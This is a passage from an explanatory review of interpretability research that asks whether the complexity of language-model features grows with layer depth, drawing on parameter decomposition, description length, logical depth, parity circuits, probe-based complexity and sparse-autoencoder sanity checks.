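For the last property, Braun and colleagues aim to minimise the total rank of the parts in use, added up over all layers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A matrix of rank 1 can be written as two lists of numbers, one of rank 2 as four lists, and so on, so rank can stand in for description length. In practice, they minimise a smooth approximation of this total.

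The method was tested on small networks with known mechanisms. In one, 50 neurons compute 100 separate functions, so each neuron helps compute several. The method found a part for each function. In another, the 50 neurons are split across two successive layers. The method still found parts for individual functions, each using neurons from both layers, but more of the parts mixed two functions together.

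This matters for the fourth premise, that the computation happened where researchers found the feature. If one mechanism spans two layers, the question of which layer is more complex has no clear answer. The method could also help with alternations. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By that definition, "cat or car" is one feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to the combination. Whether a semantic regex with an alternation counts as one feature or two could then depend on the weights rather than on how the explainer wrote it.

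The original method required too much compute for real language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method uses rank-1 pieces and learns which of them matter on each input, whereas the original always kept a fixed number. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. During training, they switch off the supposedly unneeded pieces in whatever combination does the most damage, so a decomposition does well only if those pieces really are unneeded.

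One of their examples resembles a semantic regex. Two pieces of an attention layer together detect "it" followed by certain forms of "to be". A description of that pattern would also have two components, one for each word. The pieces don't correspond exactly to the components, because a third piece does largely the same job as one of the first two.

Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so we could measure the work done in a layer by counting how many of its pieces an average input needs. To measure the work behind a feature at layer 10, we would have to count all the pieces in layers 1 to 10 that the feature depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the question of what kind of description MDL should apply to. They also developed a way to group pieces from different matrices by MDL, but rarely needed it because single pieces were usually interpretable.

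### Descriptions of a whole model

Gauderis and colleagues apply the two-part code to explanations in general. The data are now the model's behaviour, and the hypothesis is a human explanation of its parts:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given explanation)

The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures faithfulness as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation to match the model. In ordinary statistics we minimise the sum, because noise in the data limits how well any model can fit. A neural network's weights are fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a required level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. Adequate descriptions also use a threshold, but Gauderis and colleagues require every part of the explanation, not only its output, to match the corresponding part of the model.

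Complexity is hard to measure directly, so an upper limit, the compositional description length, is used instead. It is the sum, in bits, of representation complexity (parts and wiring) and interpretation complexity (matching the parts to human concepts). Only representation complexity is computed, for a toy classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or wire counts as 16.

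| Way of writing the classifier | Parts and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| three matrices, with some animal information also going to the colour part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| three matrices, with colour kept separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step saves 80 bits. Under the parsimony criterion, it also shortens the whole description unless explaining the new parts to a person takes more than 80 extra bits. Here, separating colour from animal should make the parts easier to explain, so the change meets the criterion.

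The same example shows why layers may be the wrong unit. The animal pathway has two consecutive matrices. Because the classifier is linear, we can multiply them into a single matrix, which replaces the original 136 weights with 64 without changing the output. The whole classifier then takes 1,136 bits, and the pathway has one step instead of two. Gauderis and colleagues call architectural depth an implementation choice for this reason. Real networks have nonlinear steps between matrices, so we usually can't merge them this easily, but a network's layers still may not match the steps in the shortest description of what it does.

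### Comparing the trends

The methods that have results for separate layers disagree about the shape of the curve.

| Method | What it compresses or measures | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Component count | what makes a feature fire, in a formal language | rises in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B |
| MDL probe, linguistic labels | labels, given activations | falls sharply, then mostly rises a little in ELMo |
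| MDL probe, random labels | labels, given activations | rises in ELMo |
| Surplus description length | the cost of learning to predict labels to a set accuracy | lowest at the middle layer of ELMo |
| MDL-SAE | activations | no comparison of layers |
| Effective features | the spread of activity over SAE features | rises, falls, rises and falls in Pythia-70M |
| Intrinsic dimension | the cloud of activations | peaks in intermediate layers of six models |
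| Parameter decomposition | the weights | no trend reported, and parts can span layers |
| Compositional description length | the model's parts, wiring and interpretation | no trend reported |
| Epiplexity | a dataset | does not apply to layers |

Only the component count and the probe for random labels rise throughout. The description length of random labels rises because the layers lose information about individual words, so the two measures have little in common. The studies also used different models, so the table cannot show whether the measures would disagree on the same one. Applying the MDL probes, effective features and intrinsic dimension to GPT-2 Small would show whether they do.

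### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Epiplexity does not yet apply to layers, but it addresses a general problem with MDL. Some data follow a very short rule that nobody could discover in a reasonable time, so they look random to an observer with limited computing power, even though they would be simple to one with unlimited power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore allow only models that run within a time limit T. They pick the program P that gives the shortest two-part code and report the code's two terms separately. The length of P is the epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can learn. The expected code length of the data given P is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

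They illustrate the difference with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates:

- Rule 15 gives regular patterns. The models learned them quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
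- Rule 30 gives patterns that look random. The models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Rule 54 gives a mixture of regular and irregular patterns. The models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish the three rules, because it ignores running time.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a network and add up the amount by which its error at each step exceeds its final error. The same subtraction gave 230 bits for layer A and 179 for layer B. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous and offer a stricter one that takes two to ten times as long to compute. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly.

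Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, for predicting one thing from another. We could apply it to a feature by measuring how long a program must be to predict, from the text and within a time limit, where the feature fires. The program would be very short for a feature that fires on the token "on", and longer for one that fires on a politician's surname after a title. If a feature fired with no pattern that a program could detect in that time, its epiplexity would be close to zero and its entropy high. An explainer may give the same feature a long list of unrelated components, so the component count would rank it among the most complex features in the layer.

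## Description length and the amount of computation

Finzi and colleagues set a time limit because a short program can take a very long time to run. Similarly, some short descriptions of features require a lot of computation and some long ones require hardly any, so the third premise, that a longer description means more computation, does not always hold.

### Short rules and long lists

A feature that fires on prime numbers could have a semantic regex with a single field, and so a component count of one and a length of 33 bits in the code used earlier. But to check whether a six-digit number is prime, we may have to try dividing it by all 168 primes below 1,000. Faster methods also take many steps.

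Describing a feature that fires on any of 500 unrelated tokens takes an alternation of 500 symbols, or 8,800 bits, but a transformer can detect it with almost no computation. Every token has its own embedding, and training can reserve one direction in the embeddings for the tokens on the list. This uses some of the model's memory, but the model can then read the feature with a single weighted sum before the first layer.

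A third feature fires on a row of 1s and 0s if the number of 1s is even. This rule is also short, but changing any digit changes the answer, so the model has to use every digit. A simple program would go through the row and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. This takes much less computation than testing for primes and much more than looking up a token.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, which measures how long it takes to produce something from a short description of it. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) relates Kolmogorov complexity to the length of a compressed file and logical depth to the time needed to decompress it.

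*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes several definitions that Bennett considered in turn. The first was the running time of the shortest program that outputs the string. This is fragile because a program only a few bits longer might run a thousand times faster. The next definition was therefore the running time of the fastest program that outputs the string and is at most s bits longer than the shortest.

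The version that Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends takes all programs into account. Imagine a monkey typing random bits into a computer. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer outputs x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

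Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

When b = 10, programs that finish within t steps contribute less than 1/1,024 of the probability of getting x, so it is implausible that x arose quickly.

A random string is shallow, because a program that prints it is fast and about as short as any other. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them by computing pi and throwing away the first million digits. They may therefore be deep, though Bennett notes that this is unproven.

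We can extend the idea to features by asking how long a near-shortest program takes to compute where a feature fires. The program for the list of 500 tokens is long but runs fast, while the program for the prime feature is short but runs more slowly. Logical depth is therefore a closer match for the third premise than description length is.

Logical depth is still too coarse for comparing layers. Bennett shows that it is the same on all universal computers only up to a polynomial. For example, one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. If t is 12, the number of layers in GPT-2 Small, the slower machine may need 215 steps.

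### Parity in two kinds of circuit

The number of layers a rule needs also depends on what each unit can compute. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even.

Consider first a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs. Two layers of AND and OR gates are enough for any rule: we use one AND gate for every row of inputs that should get the answer "yes", and join them with an OR gate. For parity, half of all possible rows should get a "yes", so 20 inputs require 524,288 AND gates. Extra layers reduce the number of gates, but not by enough. Katz (2008), in *Lecture on Parity*, proves that a circuit with d layers needs at least

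(1/50) × 2^(½ n^(1/2d))

gates once the number of inputs n is large enough. For any fixed d, this grows faster than any power of n.

A threshold gate works like the artificial neuron described earlier. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues (1993) explain in *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* that a single gate can't compute parity. Switching on a given input always pushes a threshold gate in the same direction, but it changes the parity sometimes from "even" to "odd" and sometimes from "odd" to "even".

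Two layers of threshold gates are enough to compute parity, which is whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even. *On Threshold Circuits for Parity* (Paturi and Saks, 1990) describes a circuit whose first layer counts pairs of inputs that are on. With four inputs, one gate fires if at least two are on, and another fires if all four are. The output gate takes the number of inputs that are on and subtracts twice the number of gates that fired, which gives 1 for odd and 0 for even.

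| Number of ones | "At least 2" gate | "At least 4" gate | Ones minus twice the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. With 20 inputs, the first layer needs 10 counting gates instead of 524,288 AND gates. The output gate also needs the original inputs, which Paturi and Saks pass along with gates that only copy. A transformer's residual stream would carry them anyway.

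The amount of computation also depends on the number of layers. With 1,000 inputs, the two-layer circuit has about 500,000 connections. Paturi and Saks show that if the number of layers can grow very slowly with the number of inputs, n, the number of connections only has to grow in proportion to n.

Some short rules need a third layer of threshold gates. One example, which takes only a few more words to state than parity, checks whether two rows of n binary digits both have a one in an odd number of positions. Hajnal and colleagues prove that three layers can compute this with a manageable number of gates, while two layers with moderate weights need a number that grows roughly as 2^(n/2).

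Description length can predict the amount of computation if the description language and the network have similar basic operations. In Feldman's language of "and", "or" and "not", parity of three features had the longest formula of the six types, and parity is also hard for circuits built from the same operations. A transformer's neurons are closer to threshold gates. An alternation of single tokens takes a transformer little computation because one weighted sum can cover all of them. A sequence needs attention to bring information from another position, and a context may need information from many positions. But the component count adds one for every symbol in an alternation and only one for a whole context, so it can be highest for the operation that takes the least computation.

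### How early a probe can read a feature

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measure a feature's complexity by the amount of computation instead of by description length. They take features from near the end of an image network and test how early in the network a simple probe can read them.

Their measure uses V-information. Ordinary mutual information measures how much a picture reveals about a feature to a reader with unlimited computing power. Encrypting the picture doesn't change it, because such a reader could undo the encryption. V-information allows only readers from a chosen class V, for whom the encrypted picture may reveal nothing. It is

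I(x → z) = H(z) − H(z given x)

Here z is the feature's value and x is the picture or a layer's activations. H(z) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log p, that a reader in V can achieve without x as input, and H(z given x) is the lowest with x as input.

Fel and colleagues use linear probes with normally distributed errors of a fixed size. In that case the V-information equals the variance of z times R², the share of the variance that the probe explains. If we scale the feature to have a variance of 1, the V-information is simply R². The complexity of a feature is then

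K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

where I₁ to Iₙ are the V-information at each of the n layers. The table works this out for four invented features in a network with four layers.

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

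A probe can read feature A from the start, so A is simple, but it can read B only at the end, so B is complex. K is an average, so it can be the same for features that become readable in different ways. For example, C and D have the same K, although C is partly readable throughout and D suddenly becomes readable at layer 3.

Fel and colleagues studied 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a single ResNet50, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. They grouped the features into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them. The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features for parts of people and for low-quality images were in the middle. The most complex included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

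"Sky" and "whiskers" are both one-word labels, but the features they name are near opposite ends of the scale. This is evidence against the third premise, but it isn't conclusive, because the labels are the researchers' shorthand for clusters and nobody scored them for accuracy. An adequate description might be longer for the whisker features than for the sky features.

Fel and colleagues then looked at where in the network the features develop. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. For the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features, they compared the final feature values with what each block received and what it added. For simple features, the residual stream carried nearly all the information after about the third block, and later blocks passed it on with little change. Complex features built up gradually, with the blocks' outputs contributing.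 The result for simple features is partly built into the measure, since a feature only gets a low K if early layers already make it readable. Fel and colleagues call the finding expected.

Features with a higher K tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. By the end of training, complex features contributed less to the network's decisions, although this pattern was absent after the first pass through the data. They still mattered collectively, because removing the most complex ones step by step reduced the network's performance.

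K also fell during training for the most important 1% of features. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. A feature's complexity as measured by K therefore depends on how long the network has trained, even if the description of what it detects stays the same.

### What linear probes miss

K relies on the assumption that every layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues consider this reasonable because training pushes a classifier towards activations that a linear readout can separate. But a network might make a later step easier by temporarily storing information in a form that a linear probe can't read, and K would then be too high.

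Suppose a layer stores two independent yes-or-no properties in separate directions, and the feature of interest fires when exactly one of them is present. If each property is present half the time, a linear probe explains none of the variance in the feature, so the layer's V-information is 0. The layer still contains the information needed, and a probe with two threshold gates in its first layer could read the feature perfectly. A larger class of probes would therefore give a lower K. K depends on the choice of probe much as component count depends on the choice of description language.

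Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network could represent some complex features more simply than it does. This makes the sedimentation result harder to interpret. K might fall because the network moves a computation to an earlier layer, or because an early layer that already has the information starts to store it in linear form.

Nobody appears to have computed K for the features of a language model and compared it with their component counts. Such a study would test the third premise directly, but it would have to compare features found at the same layer. A feature at layer 3 can't have needed more than three layers of computation, so the maximum of any measure based on layers rises with depth, whatever the features are like. If features with more components also became readable later than others from the same layer, description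 length would track the amount of computation to some extent.

### Features inherited from earlier layers

The fourth premise was that a feature is computed in the layer where researchers find it. This is false for the simple features in ResNet50, which Fel and colleagues found in the penultimate layer, because early blocks had already done nearly all the computation. The SAEs that Boggust and colleagues used can also find features computed in earlier layers, because they decompose the whole residual stream.

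Inheritance alone can make component count rise steadily. Suppose a model has 12 layers and a 12,000-feature SAE at each layer. At layer 1, every feature has one component. At each later layer, 1,000 of the one-component features are replaced by new features with two components, and the rest stay the same.

| Layer | One-component features | Two-component features | Average components | Average among new features |
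|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 6 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 1.42 | 2 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1.92 | 2 |

The average rises by the same amount at every step, but the features added at layer 12 are no more complex than those added at layer 2. Inherited features can also hide a rise in the complexity of new ones. If each layer's new features had one more component than the previous layer's, the average at layer 12 would still be well below 12, because most of the features would come from earlier layers.

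There is good evidence that features persist. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work which found that most residual stream features stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, looked at whole activations instead of single features. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's:

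later ≈ A × earlier + c

In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, this explained a large share of the variance, even between layers six apart. In Gemma, the share fell as the distance between layers increased.

Poduval and colleagues then subtracted the prediction and trained SAEs, called ReSAEs, on what was left. ReSAEs learned directions that duplicated one another less than those of ordinary SAEs. They reproduced less of Pythia's original activations, but did less damage to both models' predictions in most tests. When the researchers replaced activations at several layers of Gemma during a single run, ReSAEs raised the prediction error by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features could be active at once, and were usually better at removing misleading information without losing useful information.

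Counting the components of ReSAE features would be a better, though imperfect, test of what each layer adds. The formula removes only what is linearly predictable, so it leaves in old information that a layer has rearranged nonlinearly. If a later layer computes something new that correlates with earlier activations, the formula also removes part of that and attributes it to the earlier layer.

### Features that two layers make together

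Researchers often trace a feature back by looking for a feature with a similar direction in the previous layer. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) show how much this method can miss. They studied layer 8 of Pythia-160M using three SAEs: one for the residual stream before the layer, one for the layer's MLP output, and one for the residual stream after the layer. They looked for triples in which a feature from the stream before the layer and a feature from the MLP output together predict a feature in the stream after the layer.

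The politician's surname could arise this way. An earlier feature might record that a title came just before, and the MLP might add information about the name. To find such cases, Droste and colleagues compared the third feature's average activity z under different conditions:

interaction = z(both) − z(first) − z(second) + z(overall)

They divided the result by the standard deviation of z. For example, suppose the third feature's average activity is 6 when both of the others are active, 2 when the first is active, 1 when the second is active, and 0.5 overall. If the two features contributed separately, the average with both active would be 2.5, so the interaction is 3.5 before dividing.

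To test whether a triple was causal, they removed the MLP feature and checked whether the third feature changed by at least two standard deviations. It did in 38,125 of the 262,735 triples. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a direction similar to the third's (a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). With a cutoff of 0.4, it was still 62%.

These percentages count triples, and one feature can belong to many of them. The search also favoured combinations with a joint effect, so the result doesn't show that 88% of features arise this way. A smaller check on Gemma-3-4B covered the 30,000 highest-ranked triples and gave 54% at the 0.7 cutoff. Still, the study gives many examples of features that no layer produced on its own, so assigning all of their complexity to layer 8 would be as arbitrary as assigning it all to layer 7.

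Other dictionaries could help separate old features from new ones. *Analyze Feature Flow* notes that researchers usually train SAEs at three points in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The first two contain only what the layer has just added. Transcoder features, which describe a single MLP, also belong to a particular layer. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, are meant to identify features that the layers share. With a crosscoder, we could count a shared feature once, at the first layer where it appears. Component counts do not seem to exist for any of these dictionaries.

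### Features that prepare the output

Some late features are easier to describe by what they do than by what triggers them, like the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example from grammar. In Pythia-70M, they found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and generating a plural verb. When they removed these features from the plural subject of phrases like "the men in the park", the model continued with a singular verb such as "is" instead of "are". They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

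The effect of such a feature can be described in two words, "plural verb". A semantic regex of what triggers it could need four components (a plural noun, then optionally a preposition, an article and another noun), plus branches for other kinds of subject. The network could mark the subject as plural once and use attention to bring that mark to the place where the verb belongs, instead of checking each pattern separately. The long description would then list situations that lead to the same computation.

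Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features that were active on plural nouns, but changing those features had no effect on the verb. A description of what triggers a feature can't show whether the model uses the feature for anything.

To describe how a feature affects the output, researchers often multiply its direction by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token, then list the tokens with the highest scores. According to *From Input to Output*, in early layers this list often resembles the tokens that trigger the feature, while in late layers it comes closer to the feature's real effect on the output. In middle layers, neither the triggers nor the list reliably describes that effect, so researchers have to change the feature's activity and observe how the output changes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*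 acknowledges that listing tokens can only describe features that the model's own tokens can express.

If features that prepare the output are more common in late layers, counting only their triggers could make those layers look more complex than they are. We could test this by describing both the triggers of each feature and its effect on the output, then counting the components of each description. But a short output description would not by itself prove that a feature was easy to compute, since a feature described as "plural verb" still requires the model to find the subject.

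### How similar the middle layers are

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that most layers of a language model don't build on the results of the layer before, although the idea that complexity grows with depth suggests they would. They measured how far each layer turns a token's vector in the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. Most of the layers in between turned it by similar, much smaller angles of roughly 25 degrees. This was true for 99.6% of tokens. For the remaining 0.4%, the vector hardly changed in the middle layers. The tokens the researchers checked from this group were the first tokens of documents.

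One argument is that if features grew more complex with each layer, the vectors for simple inputs should stop changing early while those for harder inputs continue to change. This is a weak test because the model has to predict the next token at every position. Even a simple word like "on" can come before a word that is hard to predict, so the model may need to keep changing the vector for "on" in later layers.

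Comparing models of different sizes gives stronger evidence against the ladder view. The middle layers of deeper Pythia models made smaller changes, with the average angle roughly halving when the number of layers doubled. The extra layers seemed to divide the same work into smaller steps, whereas the ladder view predicts that a deeper model has the same early layers as a shallower one and adds new levels on top.

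Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also fitted a formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of many sizes. The part of the loss, or prediction error, that depends on the number of layers ℓ fell as ℓ to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. This is close to the 1/ℓ we would expect if each layer made its own noisy estimate of the same correction and the model averaged them. Averaging ℓ independent estimates reduces their typical error as 1/√ℓ, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of that error. If the layers were instead small steps along a smooth path, the researchers' theory and experiments on toy networks suggest that this part of the loss should fall as 1/ℓ³ after enough training.

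The component count can rise even when layers are similar. In the 12-layer example, every layer after the first did the same kind of work, and the average still rose steadily. But Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the size and similarity of updates don't show what the layers compute. Two layers could turn a vector by the same angle yet add features of very different complexity.

They also allow for fewer stages of computation than layers, with groups of neighbouring layers sharing a function. In one experiment, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored the original activations one position and layer at a time. Two groups of layers helped to recover the answer "Seattle". The earlier group combined the tokens of the name and retrieved information about the landmark, and the later group used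 "downtown" to extract the city. Within each group, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer. If complexity rises between such groups and not within them, the component count of each layer's new features should rise in a few jumps, even if the average over the whole residual stream rises smoothly.

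## Tests on untrained networks and on networks with known features

The fifth premise is that the component count rises with depth because of learning, not because of the architecture, the text or the tools. Researchers can test this by running the same text and tools on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. If descriptions get longer with depth there too, the rise in GPT-2 and Gemma is poor evidence about what those models learned. Nobody appears to have counted components in an untrained network, but one study compared trained and untrained networks on two related measures.

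### Description scores and token entropy

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
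- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that two occurrences of "on" have nothing in common

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE and completed the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap between trained and random networks in one-layer transformers.

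A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature is the result of learned computation. One likely reason that features in random networks score highly is that these networks preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the values of its properties, nearly all of them zero, and D contains a direction for each property. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find features that fire on the same tokens. Heap and colleagues found signs in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear steps also preserve this structure, and may add to it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

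Their other measure did separate trained from random networks. Token entropy is a measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. For each feature, they took the excerpts that activate it most and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activity that falls on each token i. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that fires only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is split equally between four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

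Average token entropy rises with depth in the trained models, but in the random versions it is usually lower and does not rise. For example, one feature at layer 16 of an untrained model fires on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest", and one at layer 24 of a model with random weights and trained embeddings fires on "tasks". These features still depended on the current token, even though many layers of random attention had mixed information between tokens. For token entropy, this is good evidence for the fifth premise, because the architecture and the text did not produce the rise by themselves.

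Entropy alone can mislead, because it is high at every layer of the noise control, whose features have no pattern that a description could capture. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against fuzzing score for individual features of the largest model. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. In the trained model this tendency was weaker, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. These features are the best candidates for learned abstractions, because they fire on many tokens that one description covers.

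Component count might rise with depth in untrained networks even though token entropy does not. One feature at layer 12 of an untrained model fires on "trainers" in all three excerpts that the paper prints, but its description lists people who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations for standards or technologies. As a semantic regex, that description would be an alternation of three fields, although the symbol "trainers" would cover the printed excerpts. Component count will rise with depth if explainers add unneeded categories like these more often at later layers.

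In the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, description accuracy fell towards the later layers in the untrained, random versions as well as the trained ones. At least part of that decline must therefore come from the architecture or the tools.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one variant, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8). Descriptions of these features scored 0.88 on a version of the detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In another variant, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.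 Roughly 30% of these features still scored above 0.7.

With tens of thousands of features, some random directions will match recognisable topics by chance. A well-described feature may therefore be a real regularity in a layer's activations without being a unit the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare component counts. If SAEs with random encoders showed the same rise in component count across layers as ordinary SAEs, we could still conclude that the activations change with depth, but not that the ordinary SAEs had found the model's own features and measured their complexity.

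### Token types in a clinical model

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* found the largest reported rise, a tenfold increase in token types per feature between layers 0 and 6 of a model of medical records. At layer 6, only 0.5% of features respond to a single token type, and the average feature responds to about 14% of the 220 types in the model's vocabulary for this dataset.

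The researchers counted token types only at those two layers, so it is unknown whether the rise continues after layer 6. They report how well the SAEs reproduce the activations at all ten points they measured. On the dataset used for the counts, the share of variance explained is lowest at layer 6, at 0.848, and recovers slightly to 0.860 at layer 9. They say a second dataset has the same low point at layer 6, but their figures for it keep falling until the last layer. They did not run the analysis on an untrained network, so the architecture could account for part of the rise.

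Token entropy is a better measure here than a count of token types, because the count gives weak responses as much weight as strong ones. One feature at layer 6 has 84% of its activity on the token for the blood thinner warfarin. If the other 16% were spread evenly over 28 more tokens, the count would be 29, but the effective number of types, calculated the same way as the number of effective features, would be 2.6.

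Even token entropy measures breadth, though, which is not the same as complexity. The table compares it with component count for four hypothetical features.

| What the feature fires on | Token entropy (bits) | Component count |
|---|---|---|
| the token "on" | 0 | 1 |
| the token "on", but only after "depend" | 0 | 2 |
| twelve colour words, equally | 3.6 | 1 |
| twelve unrelated tokens, equally | 3.6 | 12 |

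The second feature depends on information from another position, but its entropy is no higher than the first feature's. The clinical model has a feature similar to the one in the third row, which fires on three classes of drugs that doctors give together to sedate patients on ventilators. A single field could describe this feature.

### Other things that change with layer

Researchers often train SAEs with the same settings at every layer, but the resulting sparsity can differ greatly. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs for the image model DINOv2 had 552 active features per token at layer 6 and 76 at layer 11, although the dictionary for layer 11 was half as wide. Each feature can be vague when hundreds are used to reconstruct a token, but has to account for more of the token when only a few are active, which may favour specific combinations such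 as a surname after a title. Differences in sparsity could therefore raise or lower component counts even if what the model represents stays the same.

Fixing the number of active features doesn't solve the problem, because the reconstruction error then varies. The clinical SAEs used 16 active features at every layer and explained 93% of the variance at layer 2 but 85% at layer 6. With 32 active features, the SAE at layer 6 explained 94%. We could match layers by sparsity or by error, but probably not both. If the component count rose with depth under each kind of matching, neither sparsity nor error would be likely to explain the increase. The unexplained variance might also contain the most complex features.

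How often a feature fires also affects whether an SAE recovers it. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

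A feature that requires several conditions is rarer than any one of them. If two independent conditions each hold on 1% of tokens, a feature that requires both fires on 0.01%. SAEs are more likely to miss rare features, and therefore those with long descriptions. If late layers have more of these, description length rises more steeply with depth than the measurements show. Frequency also affects which excerpts the explainer receives. The ten strongest excerpts are the top 10% for a feature that fires in 100 excerpts but the top 0.01% for one that fires in 100,000, and those from the more frequent feature may be unusually alike.

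The explainer can also miss conditions if the excerpts it receives are too short. Boggust and colleagues used excerpts of up to 32 tokens. Suppose a late feature fires on a surname only if the text introduced that person as a politician 100 tokens earlier. The explainer would see the surname without the introduction, so it would probably write a description with one component. Describing the same features from excerpts of 32, 128 and 512 tokens would show whether descriptions of late features grow more than those of early features.

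Finally, features in deeper layers are less reproducible. In the clinical model, 42.3% of layer 0 features reappeared in SAEs trained from other random starting points, compared with 21.0% at layer 6 and 19.8% at layer 9. Component counts for late layers should therefore be averaged over several SAEs.

### The random hierarchy model

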